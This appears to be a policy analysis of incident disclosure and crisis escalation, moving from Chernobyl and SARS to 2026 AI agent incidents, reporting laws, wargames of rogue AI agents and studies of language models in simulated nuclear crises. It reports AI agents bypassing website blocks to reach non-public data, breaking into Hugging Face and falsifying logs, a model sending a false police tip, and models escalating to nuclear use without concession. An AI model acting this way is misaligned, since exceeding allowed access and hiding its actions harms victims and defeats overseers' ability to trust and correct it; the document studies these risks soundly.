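On the morning of Monday 28 April 1986, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 km from Chernobyl. Workers first suspected a leak at their own plant but ruled that out. The wind and the mix of radioactive particles pointed to a Soviet reactor. When Swedish diplomats asked in Moscow, officials said they knew of no accident. At nine that evening, the Soviet government admitted in a brief televised statement that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not speak about it in public until 14 May.

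Very little changed between the denial and the statement except d, which rose almost to 1. This fits the rule, although anyone can choose values of H, C and K afterwards that make a decision look reasonable. The Soviet leaders were also badly informed at first, because officials at the plant had played down the damage. Some of the delay therefore came from confusion, which no penalty would have removed.

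Secrecy also delayed foreign help to the Soviet Union. Its diplomats asked Swedish and West German experts how to put out burning graphite only after the announcement. States that hide accidents from foreigners also tend to hide them from their own engineers, and in the Soviet case this did more damage than the delay. In 1975, a reactor of the same type near Leningrad had suffered a partial meltdown that revealed some of the design's dangers, but the operators at Chernobyl were never properly told.

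Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of an accident whose radiation may cross a border and affect their safety. The state can notify them directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and must give the time, place and nature of the accident.

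The convention covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", including those on warships, but not nuclear weapons. Article 3 lets states report other accidents voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would report those involving weapons. So the negotiators obtained a duty to report accidents whose disclosure would do states fairly little harm, but only a promise to report those that might reveal military secrets.

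The convention does not penalize governments that fail to report. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that appeared to come from the southern Urals, and no government has accepted responsibility. In August 2019, an explosion during a weapons test on Russia's White Sea coast killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Western analysts suspected that the weapon was a nuclear-powered missile. Within days, several Russian stations in the international network that monitors for nuclear tests stopped sending data, and a Russian official said that sharing the data was voluntary.

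### SARS and Omicron

The first known cases of SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. China reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 11 February 2003, after the WHO had heard rumours of it. Ten days later, an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

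The 2003 SARS outbreak killed about 770 people worldwide. Officials in Beijing kept understating the number of cases until a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, contradicted them in a letter that reached the foreign press in April. On 20 April, the government raised its count for the capital from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor.

China had not broken any international rule by waiting, because the International Health Regulations then in force required reports of only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments rewrote the regulations in 2005, and a state must now notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. Officials consider whether the event is serious, is unusual, may spread abroad or may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If any two of these are true, the state must report it.

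The new rules also raised d. The WHO may act on information from doctors, journalists or other countries, and can ask the government concerned to confirm it within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other states.

The regulations have done less to reduce C. A country that restricts travel more than the WHO advises is supposed to explain its scientific reasons, but it faces no sanction under the regulations if it has none. In late November 2021, South African scientists identified a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron, and their government reported it at once. Within about two days, Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice. Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands before the South African announcement.

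South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at detecting variants. Under the rule, South Africa faced a high C for reporting something it could probably have kept quiet for another week or two. It reported anyway, perhaps because its scientists worked in the open and its officials valued their reputation for openness. A more secretive government might conclude from South Africa's treatment that it should hide or delay such a report.

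### Two incidents at OpenAI

In June 2026, an AI agent at the American company OpenAI was researching public spending on medicine for an internal test. The agent got around blocks on an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

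| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing old test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
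| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator hear of it |

The harm was small, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, but 84 days passed between the breach and the email. For about 55 of those days, the company itself had not recorded the breach, so a duty to report could not have helped. It spent the other 29 "validating and investigating the facts", in its own words, quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI has since said that it wanted to give a full account and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

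Australian officials had their own reasons to keep the incident quiet for a while. A briefing for the minister described it as low in impact but sensitive because of media interest in AI. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A rival state that had caused an incident would have much stronger reasons to stay silent than Australia, which was the victim and an ally of OpenAI's home country.

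The other incident became public through its victim, Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack by its agents to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it said so publicly the next day. VOA reports that the agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Even an honest developer may therefore need time to work out what its system has done.

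The victim's announcement also raised d for other incidents. The Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to review its earlier runs and find the Medicare breach in Australia, which might otherwise still be unknown.

Other companies besides OpenAI have found such incidents late. An Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company took 72 days to notice. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by one of its models. Both figures come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a founder of a security company. He counts roughly 30 cases that four American laboratories disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates the true number is above 80. He sells protection against such incidents, but nobody disputes that many of them came to light late. CNA's *Trump's AI task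 force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* also describes delays of weeks or months, and reports that independent researchers found some of the incidents first.

### What must companies tell their governments?

A government cannot warn a rival about an incident that its own companies have not reported to it. The US government could not have told Australia about the Medicare breach in June or July 2026, because OpenAI had not noticed it. The disclosure rule therefore has to make reporting the better choice for both the company and the state.

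For a company, the main risks of reporting an incident are lawsuits and lost business. A candid report sets out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which makes it valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor, as Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A company may also fear that its own government will take its product off the market. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

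By early December 2026, the United States had no federal law requiring AI developers to report incidents of this kind. In October, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's task force on AI, warned companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". But they discussed no new laws or rules at their first formal meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, is designing a reporting system for companies. He has also threatened to use export controls against those that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. This threat may raise K, but companies can't tell in advance what would trigger the controls.

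On 16 October, three federal agencies published guidance on incidents during AI training and testing. It covers near misses as well as any case where an agent takes significant steps without instruction and breaks its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. This is a much better definition than one that requires injuries, but sharing the information is voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that one of the offices meant to receive the reports has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year.

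The binding rules come from American states, the European Union and, for network security in general, China.

| Place | What must be reported | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Nothing specific to AI; voluntary guidance | None |
| California, since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents at frontier developers | 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents at frontier developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
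| European Union, since August 2025 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
| China, since November 2025 | Serious network security incidents, whether or not AI is involved | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators |

New York's 72 hours begin when a company determines that an incident has happened or has good reason to believe so, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the law probably would not have covered the Medicare breach even if it had been in force. If it had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by about 15 August instead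 of writing on 10 September. The law keeps the reports out of the state's public records system, which reduces C for the companies.

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach, a major incident, did not meet the state's reporting threshold, although OpenAI did notify European authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The brief, by a British-American research organisation, recommends extending reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training and testing. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give companies 15 days to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. The bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and the Hugging Face breach began inside a test.

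China has the shortest reporting deadlines, but they apply to whoever runs the affected network. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the hospital would have to report it. If a model got around its limits inside a developer's own test environment and damaged no network, the developer might have nothing to report. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2026, discusses the danger of AI escaping human control, but it is a policy document, not a law. Under these rules, Beijing may not learn about a dangerous model until it has attacked a Chinese network.

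None of these rules requires the authority that receives a report to warn a rival state. They also cover only incidents that a company detects, so good monitoring matters at least as much as a short deadline.

Harsher laws may discourage reporting. After the Medicare breach, Australia accepted 18 recommendations from an official review, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. One is to consider requiring companies to report AI incidents within a set time. Penalties for failing to do so would raise K. Another is to consider a new criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm. This could make developers more careful, but it would also raise C, because a company that reported an incident might be supplying evidence against itself. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which give legal protection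 to companies that report early and candidly. That protection would need limits, so that a careless company couldn't escape responsibility just by reporting the incident.

### Should governments treat AI incidents like disease outbreaks?

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues that a Cold War-style hotline suits only part of the problem. A few states own all the nuclear weapons and keep them in known places under a chain of command, whereas AI models spread through ordinary commerce. Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many models, in February 2026 to a majority in September. American companies use them too. If one of these models had a dangerous flaw, it would already be in use in many countries, much as a virus has often left a country before anyone identifies it. Yang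 therefore wants an early-warning system.

The health regulations offer useful ideas for AI reporting rules. They require a report when an event *may* become an emergency, so a state doesn't have to wait for deaths. The four questions they use to assess an event would need only small changes to fit AI. For the Medicare breach, the answer to two of them would probably have been yes, since it was unusual and had already crossed a border. Specialists on relations with China have not agreed on a threshold that low. Triolo told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be likely to trigger a US–China warning, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as the shutdown of a hospital.

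Outsiders can discover a disease outbreak more easily than an AI incident. Patients fall ill wherever the virus spreads, and any competent laboratory can identify it. The victim of an attack by an AI agent may not notice it, or may mistake it for an ordinary intrusion by criminals. Often only the developer can connect the attack to a particular model, which keeps d low. More reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which GovAI has proposed, would help, as would independent investigations of serious cases.

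The comparison with disease outbreaks is weakest when an AI incident reveals a weapon. South Africa revealed no military secret when it published the genetic sequence of Omicron. A full account of an escaped AI agent might show that a state has a model able to break into power grids, and which unrepaired flaws the model uses. Another state could use that information to repair its own systems or to attack someone else's. Health officials would not usually treat information about a virus as something to trade. But Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Zier, who leads OpenAI's work on national security strategy, urged American negotiators to consider what they could expect from China in return for whatever they share.

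A government may also hide an outbreak caused by its own weapons programme. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. An honest report would have revealed its biological weapons programme, which a treaty forbade, and the harm to Moscow would have far outweighed any help from abroad. Moscow kept to the story until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

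An AI warning system could avoid part of this problem by requiring less information at first. A government might initially report only that an agent is loose, which kinds of system it attacks and how to block it, leaving out who built it and what it was for. That would be enough for a hospital to protect itself. This approach would work best for accidents at commercial laboratories, where most of the known incidents have begun. For a military model, even a short message would confirm that the model exists, and a government that thought it could contain the damage quietly would probably try to do so before reporting it.

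## What pushes leaders toward acting alone once a crisis has begun?

A government can't hide an attack that kills people in the street the way it can hide a laboratory accident. Its leaders have to respond, usually before they know who or what is responsible. No government has yet faced a deadly attack by AI agents that nobody could attribute, so the best evidence about how leaders might behave comes from exercises and from older crises with some of the same features.

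### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Smith and colleagues ran their Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different players each time. The sessions required no preparation. The players played members of the Principals Committee, the group of cabinet members and agency heads who advise the US president on security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

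| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Thirty-three of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials. Nine of the twelve players in the third group were junior analysts.

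In the first turn, all four groups debated who had carried out the attack in Los Angeles. They wanted to pre-empt China if China was responsible, but to work with China if a rogue AI agent was. A wrong guess would therefore make the right response harder to carry out later.

All four groups also wanted to know what would come next. They said uncertainty about further attacks would push them to respond more aggressively and to try to prevent the next attack, even if doing so was disruptive. They worried that China or another state might exploit the confusion, and asked for ways to deter this. A rival could therefore look dangerous to them even if it had nothing to do with the attack.

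The second turn was set a week later. AI agents had spread through networks around the world and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals. In every run, players now considered cooperation with China vital and wished the two governments had already set up a private line for such a crisis. A government that had spent the week mobilising against China would have had a lot to undo before using such a line.

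No team played China, so nobody learned whether Beijing would have answered a call or how it would have read American ship movements. Notetakers recorded the discussions and RAND analysts picked out the main themes, but did not count how many players favoured each response. The designers changed the scenario slightly between runs and had the players discuss prepared courses of action, which may have steered the debate. In the second turn, the facilitators told the players who was responsible, whereas a real government might still be guessing a month later. Girven, who writes for RAND, counts 52 runs of nine such scenarios, one of them about a Chinese rush to build advanced AI. Comparing the runs may show which of these reactions are common.

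### Choosing before the culprit is known

Suppose a government under attack has three options, and its losses, which are invented here, depend on whether a hostile state is responsible. Mobilising against that state leads to a loss of 20 if the state is guilty, because readiness prevents worse harm. If the state is innocent, the loss is 100, because the two sides confront each other while the real attacker spreads. Seeking a joint shutdown of networks leads to a loss of 80 if the state is guilty, because the attacker gains time and learns about the victim's defences, but only 10 if the state is innocent. If the government hardens its own systems while it waits for better evidence, it loses 45 either way.

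Let q be the chance that the hostile state is responsible. The average loss from mobilising is 20q + 100(1 − q), or 100 − 80q. The average loss from a joint shutdown is 80q + 10(1 − q), or 10 + 70q.

| Option | Average loss at q = 0.3 | At q = 0.6 | At q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise | 76 | 52 | 36 |
| Seek a joint shutdown | 31 | 52 | 66 |
| Harden and wait | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The joint shutdown is best when q is below 0.5, hardening is best when q is between 0.5 and about 0.69, and mobilising is best when q is higher. Hardening will always turn out to have been the second-best choice once the truth is known, but it avoids both of the serious mistakes.

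Fear of further attacks raises the expected loss from hardening and waiting. If that loss is 55 instead of 45, hardening is no longer the best option at any value of q. The government then switches straight from a joint shutdown to mobilising at q = 0.6, so one new piece of evidence could turn a request for help into a confrontation. This may be why uncertainty about further attacks moved the players in the RAND exercise toward aggressive options. Good backups reduce the loss from waiting. If it is only 30, hardening is best from about q = 0.29 to q = 0.875.

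The example also gives a value for attribution. Suppose q is 0.6. A government that could learn the truth at once would mobilise with a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 20, and otherwise seek a joint shutdown, for a loss of 10. Its average loss would be 16. Without that knowledge, its lowest possible average loss is 45, so reliable attribution would reduce the average loss by 29 points. Players in every run of the exercise suggested that the US government should invest more in attribution.

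The example so far assumes that an innocent rival would agree to a joint shutdown. Suppose instead that the rival is as likely to refuse as to accept, and that the delay from a refusal would mean a loss of 60 for the government. The average loss from approaching an innocent rival then rises from 10 to 35, and a joint shutdown is best only if q is below about 0.22. A government that is fairly sure its rival is innocent may still not ask for help, because it expects a refusal.

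### Time, evidence, politics and plans

In October 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On the first day, most advisers favoured air strikes. Kennedy kept the discovery secret for six days while they argued, then chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the meetings, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been far riskier.

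Leaders would not get six quiet days after an attack like the one in Los Angeles, and identifying the attacker could take longer than that. OpenAI needed a week to find that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, even though it had its own records. A government investigating a foreign model would have only the traces left on the victims' machines.

Leaders also tend to receive worst-case intelligence. Intelligence officers usually face more blame for missing an attack than for raising a false alarm, so they have reason to stress the most threatening explanation. They may also forget that the rival is frightened too. Suppose the government first puts q, the probability that the rival is guilty, at 0.4, and then satellites show the rival's forces going on alert. Suppose also that the chance of an alert is 60% if the rival is guilty and 45% if it is innocent, since the same agents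 may be attacking it as well. The alert then raises q only to 0.47, and a joint shutdown is still the best choice. If analysts overlook the rival's fear and put the chance of an alert from an innocent rival at 10%, q rises to 0.8 and mobilising looks best.

A false alarm is less dangerous if officials can check it quickly. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Fighter planes took off, but within minutes officers had checked radar and satellite data, which showed no missiles. No comparable sensor can show whether a foreign government controls a piece of malicious software.

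Politics at home can make cooperation look like weakness. As part of the settlement over Cuba, Kennedy promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, but he insisted on keeping the promise secret so that he would not seem to have given in. Asking a suspected enemy for help days after an attack might be even harder to defend. Suppose a leader who asks would lose 14 points of support at home. The leader then counts the loss from a joint shutdown as 24 + 70q and prefers it only if q is below 0.3. At q = 0.4, the leader chooses to harden and wait, with a loss of 45, although the country would lose 38 from a joint shutdown.

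The public may also act on its own. Players in two of the RAND runs discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck systems needed for the recovery.

Plans made before a crisis also limit what leaders can do once it begins. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II believed for a few hours that Britain would keep France out of the coming war, and he wanted to send the whole German army east against Russia. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him this was impossible because the army's only current plan began with an attack in the west. A German railway general later insisted that the trains could have been redirected, but nobody had prepared the timetables.

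Armed forces keep detailed plans for wars with hostile states, but players in the RAND exercise found no plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down machines compromised in an attack by a rogue AI agent. They did not know which infrastructure to unplug first, so they started from the government's general list of critical sectors. They also wanted rules of engagement for fighting an AI agent, which do not exist. A president who asked for options on the evening of an attack might find that the most complete ones assumed a hostile state was responsible, even if that was unlikely.

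### Does advice from AI make escalation more likely?

Armed forces are adopting AI partly to make decisions faster than their opponents. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has this aim and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The US treasury secretary said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in such decisions. But a person with two minutes to approve a recommendation may have little choice but to trust it. Tong Zhao of Princeton University, quoted in Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, expects that very short timelines will give military planners stronger incentives to rely on AI.

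Researchers have studied what models might recommend by having them play national leaders in simulated crises. An early paper, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider, Rivera and others, 2024), reported that all five models tested escalated to some extent. Those models are now long out of date.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement, and neither model saw the other's choice until both had moved.

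At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for nuclear threats, a much milder step, so press reports quoting the figure may refer to either. The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when they were losing.

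Deadlines had a large effect on one model, GPT-5.2. It was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against the other models, but it won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its typical peak on Payne's escalation scale rose from 175 to 900. On that scale, tactical nuclear use begins at 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

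Payne's simulation also included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. The model knew this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but accidents twice escalated its lesser nuclear actions to that level. Some models used their own accidents to seem more reckless than they were. If a state's AI agents attacked a neighbour by mistake, the neighbour could likewise see only the damage and have to guess the intention.

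The goal of Payne's game was to win, which may explain much of the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear powers in a border dispute and let them set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The models avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear strikes. They ran each version only a few times, and their design differed from Payne's in at least two ways, so they do not claim to know the cause. If the goal matters, a government that asks a model how to win a crisis may get much more dangerous advice than one that asks how to end it.

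*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of long games to ask eight models what a state should do in 76 crises, with five possible answers from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. They recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, but in 10% when they advised the United States in the same situations.

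The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know how easily the answer could have been different. A study that Jensen and colleagues cite found that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

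Most of these experiments did not compare models with humans. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that in one that did, models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. None of the experiments tested what models recommend when both sides face a rogue AI agent. The questions by Jensen and colleagues also did not offer the options of messaging the rival privately or requesting more information, which might be the most useful first steps in such a crisis.

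Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames run with language models should not guide crisis response without a safety case, a documented and checkable argument that the system is safe for that use. By this standard, the experiments are useful for finding faults in the models but can't predict what a government would do. Given their combined results, today's models are unlikely to reliably restrain leaders already under pressure to act.

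### What European officials did

In 2026, RAND ran three exercises in Europe with the UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. Between fifteen and twenty senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members in their own countries' sessions. They had to stop criminals who were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model.

The attackers were criminals, so the officials had no foreign state to mobilise against, but other things delayed them. They had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Acting against FlowGPT's developer would have meant admitting that the government had failed to control a company it had funded. They also had no independent way to check what the developer told them about the model's risks.

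The officials debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with a small group of trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. RAND does not report that they chose either. They saw a need for international cooperation, but negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. The protective measures they discussed, such as restricting access to the model and testing critical systems with simulated attacks, were ones a government could take at home. So although they looked to their allies for help, they probably had to rely on national measures at first.

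Sharing a description of the flaw only with allies keeps it away from hostile spies. But it leaves computers in other countries unprotected, and criminals can use those computers to attack the allies. This became a bigger problem in the second turn, once criminals could switch to the freely downloadable rival model.

These exercises can't show that Europeans are more cooperative than Americans, since the two sets of players faced different crises. A German cabinet that suspected Russia of killing 26 people in Berlin might also have wanted to move first.

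### When acting alone is the right choice

In the first hours of an attack, a government should take no-regret measures, such as disconnecting its own infected machines, without waiting for other states or a better estimate of q. These measures also leave room for cooperation later. In the earlier example, 10,000 copies double every day. Suppose countries A, B and C need three days to agree on a joint shutdown. If A waits, there will be 80,000 copies to remove. If A removes the half on its own machines on the first day and keeps those machines disconnected, there will be 40,000, and B and C will have no reason to break off the talks.

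One person can sometimes protect almost everyone. On 12 May 2017, a self-spreading program called WannaCry began encrypting files on computers in about 150 countries, including hospitals in Britain and government offices in Russia. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that each copy tried to contact a web address that did not exist. He registered it, without at first realising what this would do, and copies that could reach it stopped spreading. He did not ask any government for permission, and many more people would have lost their files if he had waited for it. But versions that did not depend on the address soon appeared, and owners in every country still had to repair their own machines.

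The case for acting alone is weaker when a defensive step looks like preparation for war. The players in the RAND exercise counted stronger defences for military command and communications as a no-regret measure, having checked their measures against every possible attacker. But a government also needs to consider how a rival that did not attack will interpret them. That rival might take a sudden move of military traffic to backup networks as a sign that an attack is coming. A short message to the rival would help if a line still worked, but players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. A government that isolates itself therefore needs to set up a separate, secure line first.

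Players noted that many of the robots in the United States may come from abroad, so even a shutdown at home may require help from foreign manufacturers to switch them off safely. Isolation also doesn't stop copies of the AI in other countries, and it does more damage every day because hospitals, banks and factories need the connections the government has cut.

Removing an agent from machines in another country is a much more serious step than isolating machines at home. A government that broke into a rival's hospital network to delete the agent would look much like another attacker, and its tools could also be used for spying.

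In 2023, the French security company Sekoia gained control of an internet address that computers in more than 170 countries were contacting for instructions. The computers were infected with a version of PlugX, malicious software that the US government links to hackers working for China. Sekoia could have told all of them to delete it, but left the decision to each country's authorities. French police began removing the software in 2024, and by January 2025 the FBI had deleted it from about 4,200 computers in the United States, with permission from the courts.

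Asking each country for permission respected its authority over its own networks, but about 16 months passed between Sekoia's takeover of the address and the end of the American operation. The delay was tolerable because the software had lost contact with its operators. A rogue agent whose copies double every day would leave no time to ask each country in turn, so governments that wanted to remove it without breaking into each other's networks would have to agree on permission before the crisis.

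## When does a rival's lead make sabotage or attack look rational?

Preventive action against a rival's AI project can look rational before anything has gone wrong, even if both governments prefer peace and understand each other perfectly.

### The promise a rising state cannot make

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should always be some division that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that states sometimes fight anyway partly because they cannot credibly promise not to use power they will hold later, which is known as the commitment problem. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war for this reason alone.

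In an invented example, countries A and B divide a stake, such as influence over a region, worth 1 per period. If they fight, the winner takes the whole stake from then on, and each side loses 0.1 per period because of the war. Today each has an even chance of winning, so A can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period from a war. By the next period, B will have an AI system that gives it a 90% chance of winning.

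B could then expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 a period from a war, so it would refuse any division that gave it less, leaving A with at most 0.2. B can try to persuade A to wait by giving up the whole of the present stake, but that is worth only 1. B can also promise, perhaps sincerely, to keep sharing equally once it is stronger. But A can work out in advance that B will then do better by demanding 0.8.

A therefore compares war, which gives it 0.4 in every period, with peace, which gives it 1 now and 0.2 in each later period. Let W be the weight A gives to all later periods together, if the present counts as 1. War is worth 0.4(1 + W) and peace is worth 1 + 0.2W, so war is worth more when W is above 3. If A's chance of winning today is only 40%, war is worth 0.3 a period, and W has to be above 7 for A to prefer it.

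| Weight of the future (W) | Best possible peace | War now, 50% chance of winning | War now, 40% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

W is 3 for a government that values each period at three quarters of the one before, and 7 for one that values each at seven eighths. So the more a government cares about the future, the more likely it is to attack. A short-sighted leader would accept B's generous offer and leave the consequences to a successor.

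War is better for A in this example because A's chance of winning falls by 0.4 in a single step, while the two sides together would lose only 0.2 by fighting. If the chance fell from 0.5 to 0.35, A could still get up to 0.45 in each later period, and peace would be better however much A cared about the future. Peace would also be better if the chance fell to 0.1 in four equal steps, because B could compensate A at each step. A sudden breakthrough in AI is therefore more dangerous than a lead that grows slowly.

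The problem is worse when each side loses less by fighting. If each side lost 0.02 instead of 0.1, war would be worthwhile once W was above about 1.4. Covert sabotage may seem to carry losses that small, but it usually only delays a project, whereas the war in the example settles the contest permanently.

In 1914 Moltke, the German chief of staff, reasoned much like country A. Russia was expanding its army and building railways toward Germany. According to the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, Moltke told him in the spring that Russia would be too strong in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. Historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the war.

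Fifty years later, the United States faced a similar choice and held back. American officials had discussed ways to stop China from building a nuclear bomb, and in July 1963 an envoy sounded out Khrushchev about joint action, without success. President Johnson's senior advisers rejected an unprovoked American strike in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb the next month. A State Department study had found that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack.

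Some people expect advanced AI to cause a much larger fall. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use "trampling" for the worst case, in which the United States uses powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They think it is unclear whether AI could ever give a state that much power. But a rival that believes AI could do so, as *The Manhattan Trap* assumes, may risk nuclear war to prevent it.

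A rival may also fear a lead that belongs to a private company. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a program from the company now called Google DeepMind that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. The US government could therefore become a target because of a system it neither owns nor controls.

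### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The prospect of an attack might deter a government from starting an AI project that threatens its rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes this argument and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI on its own can expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

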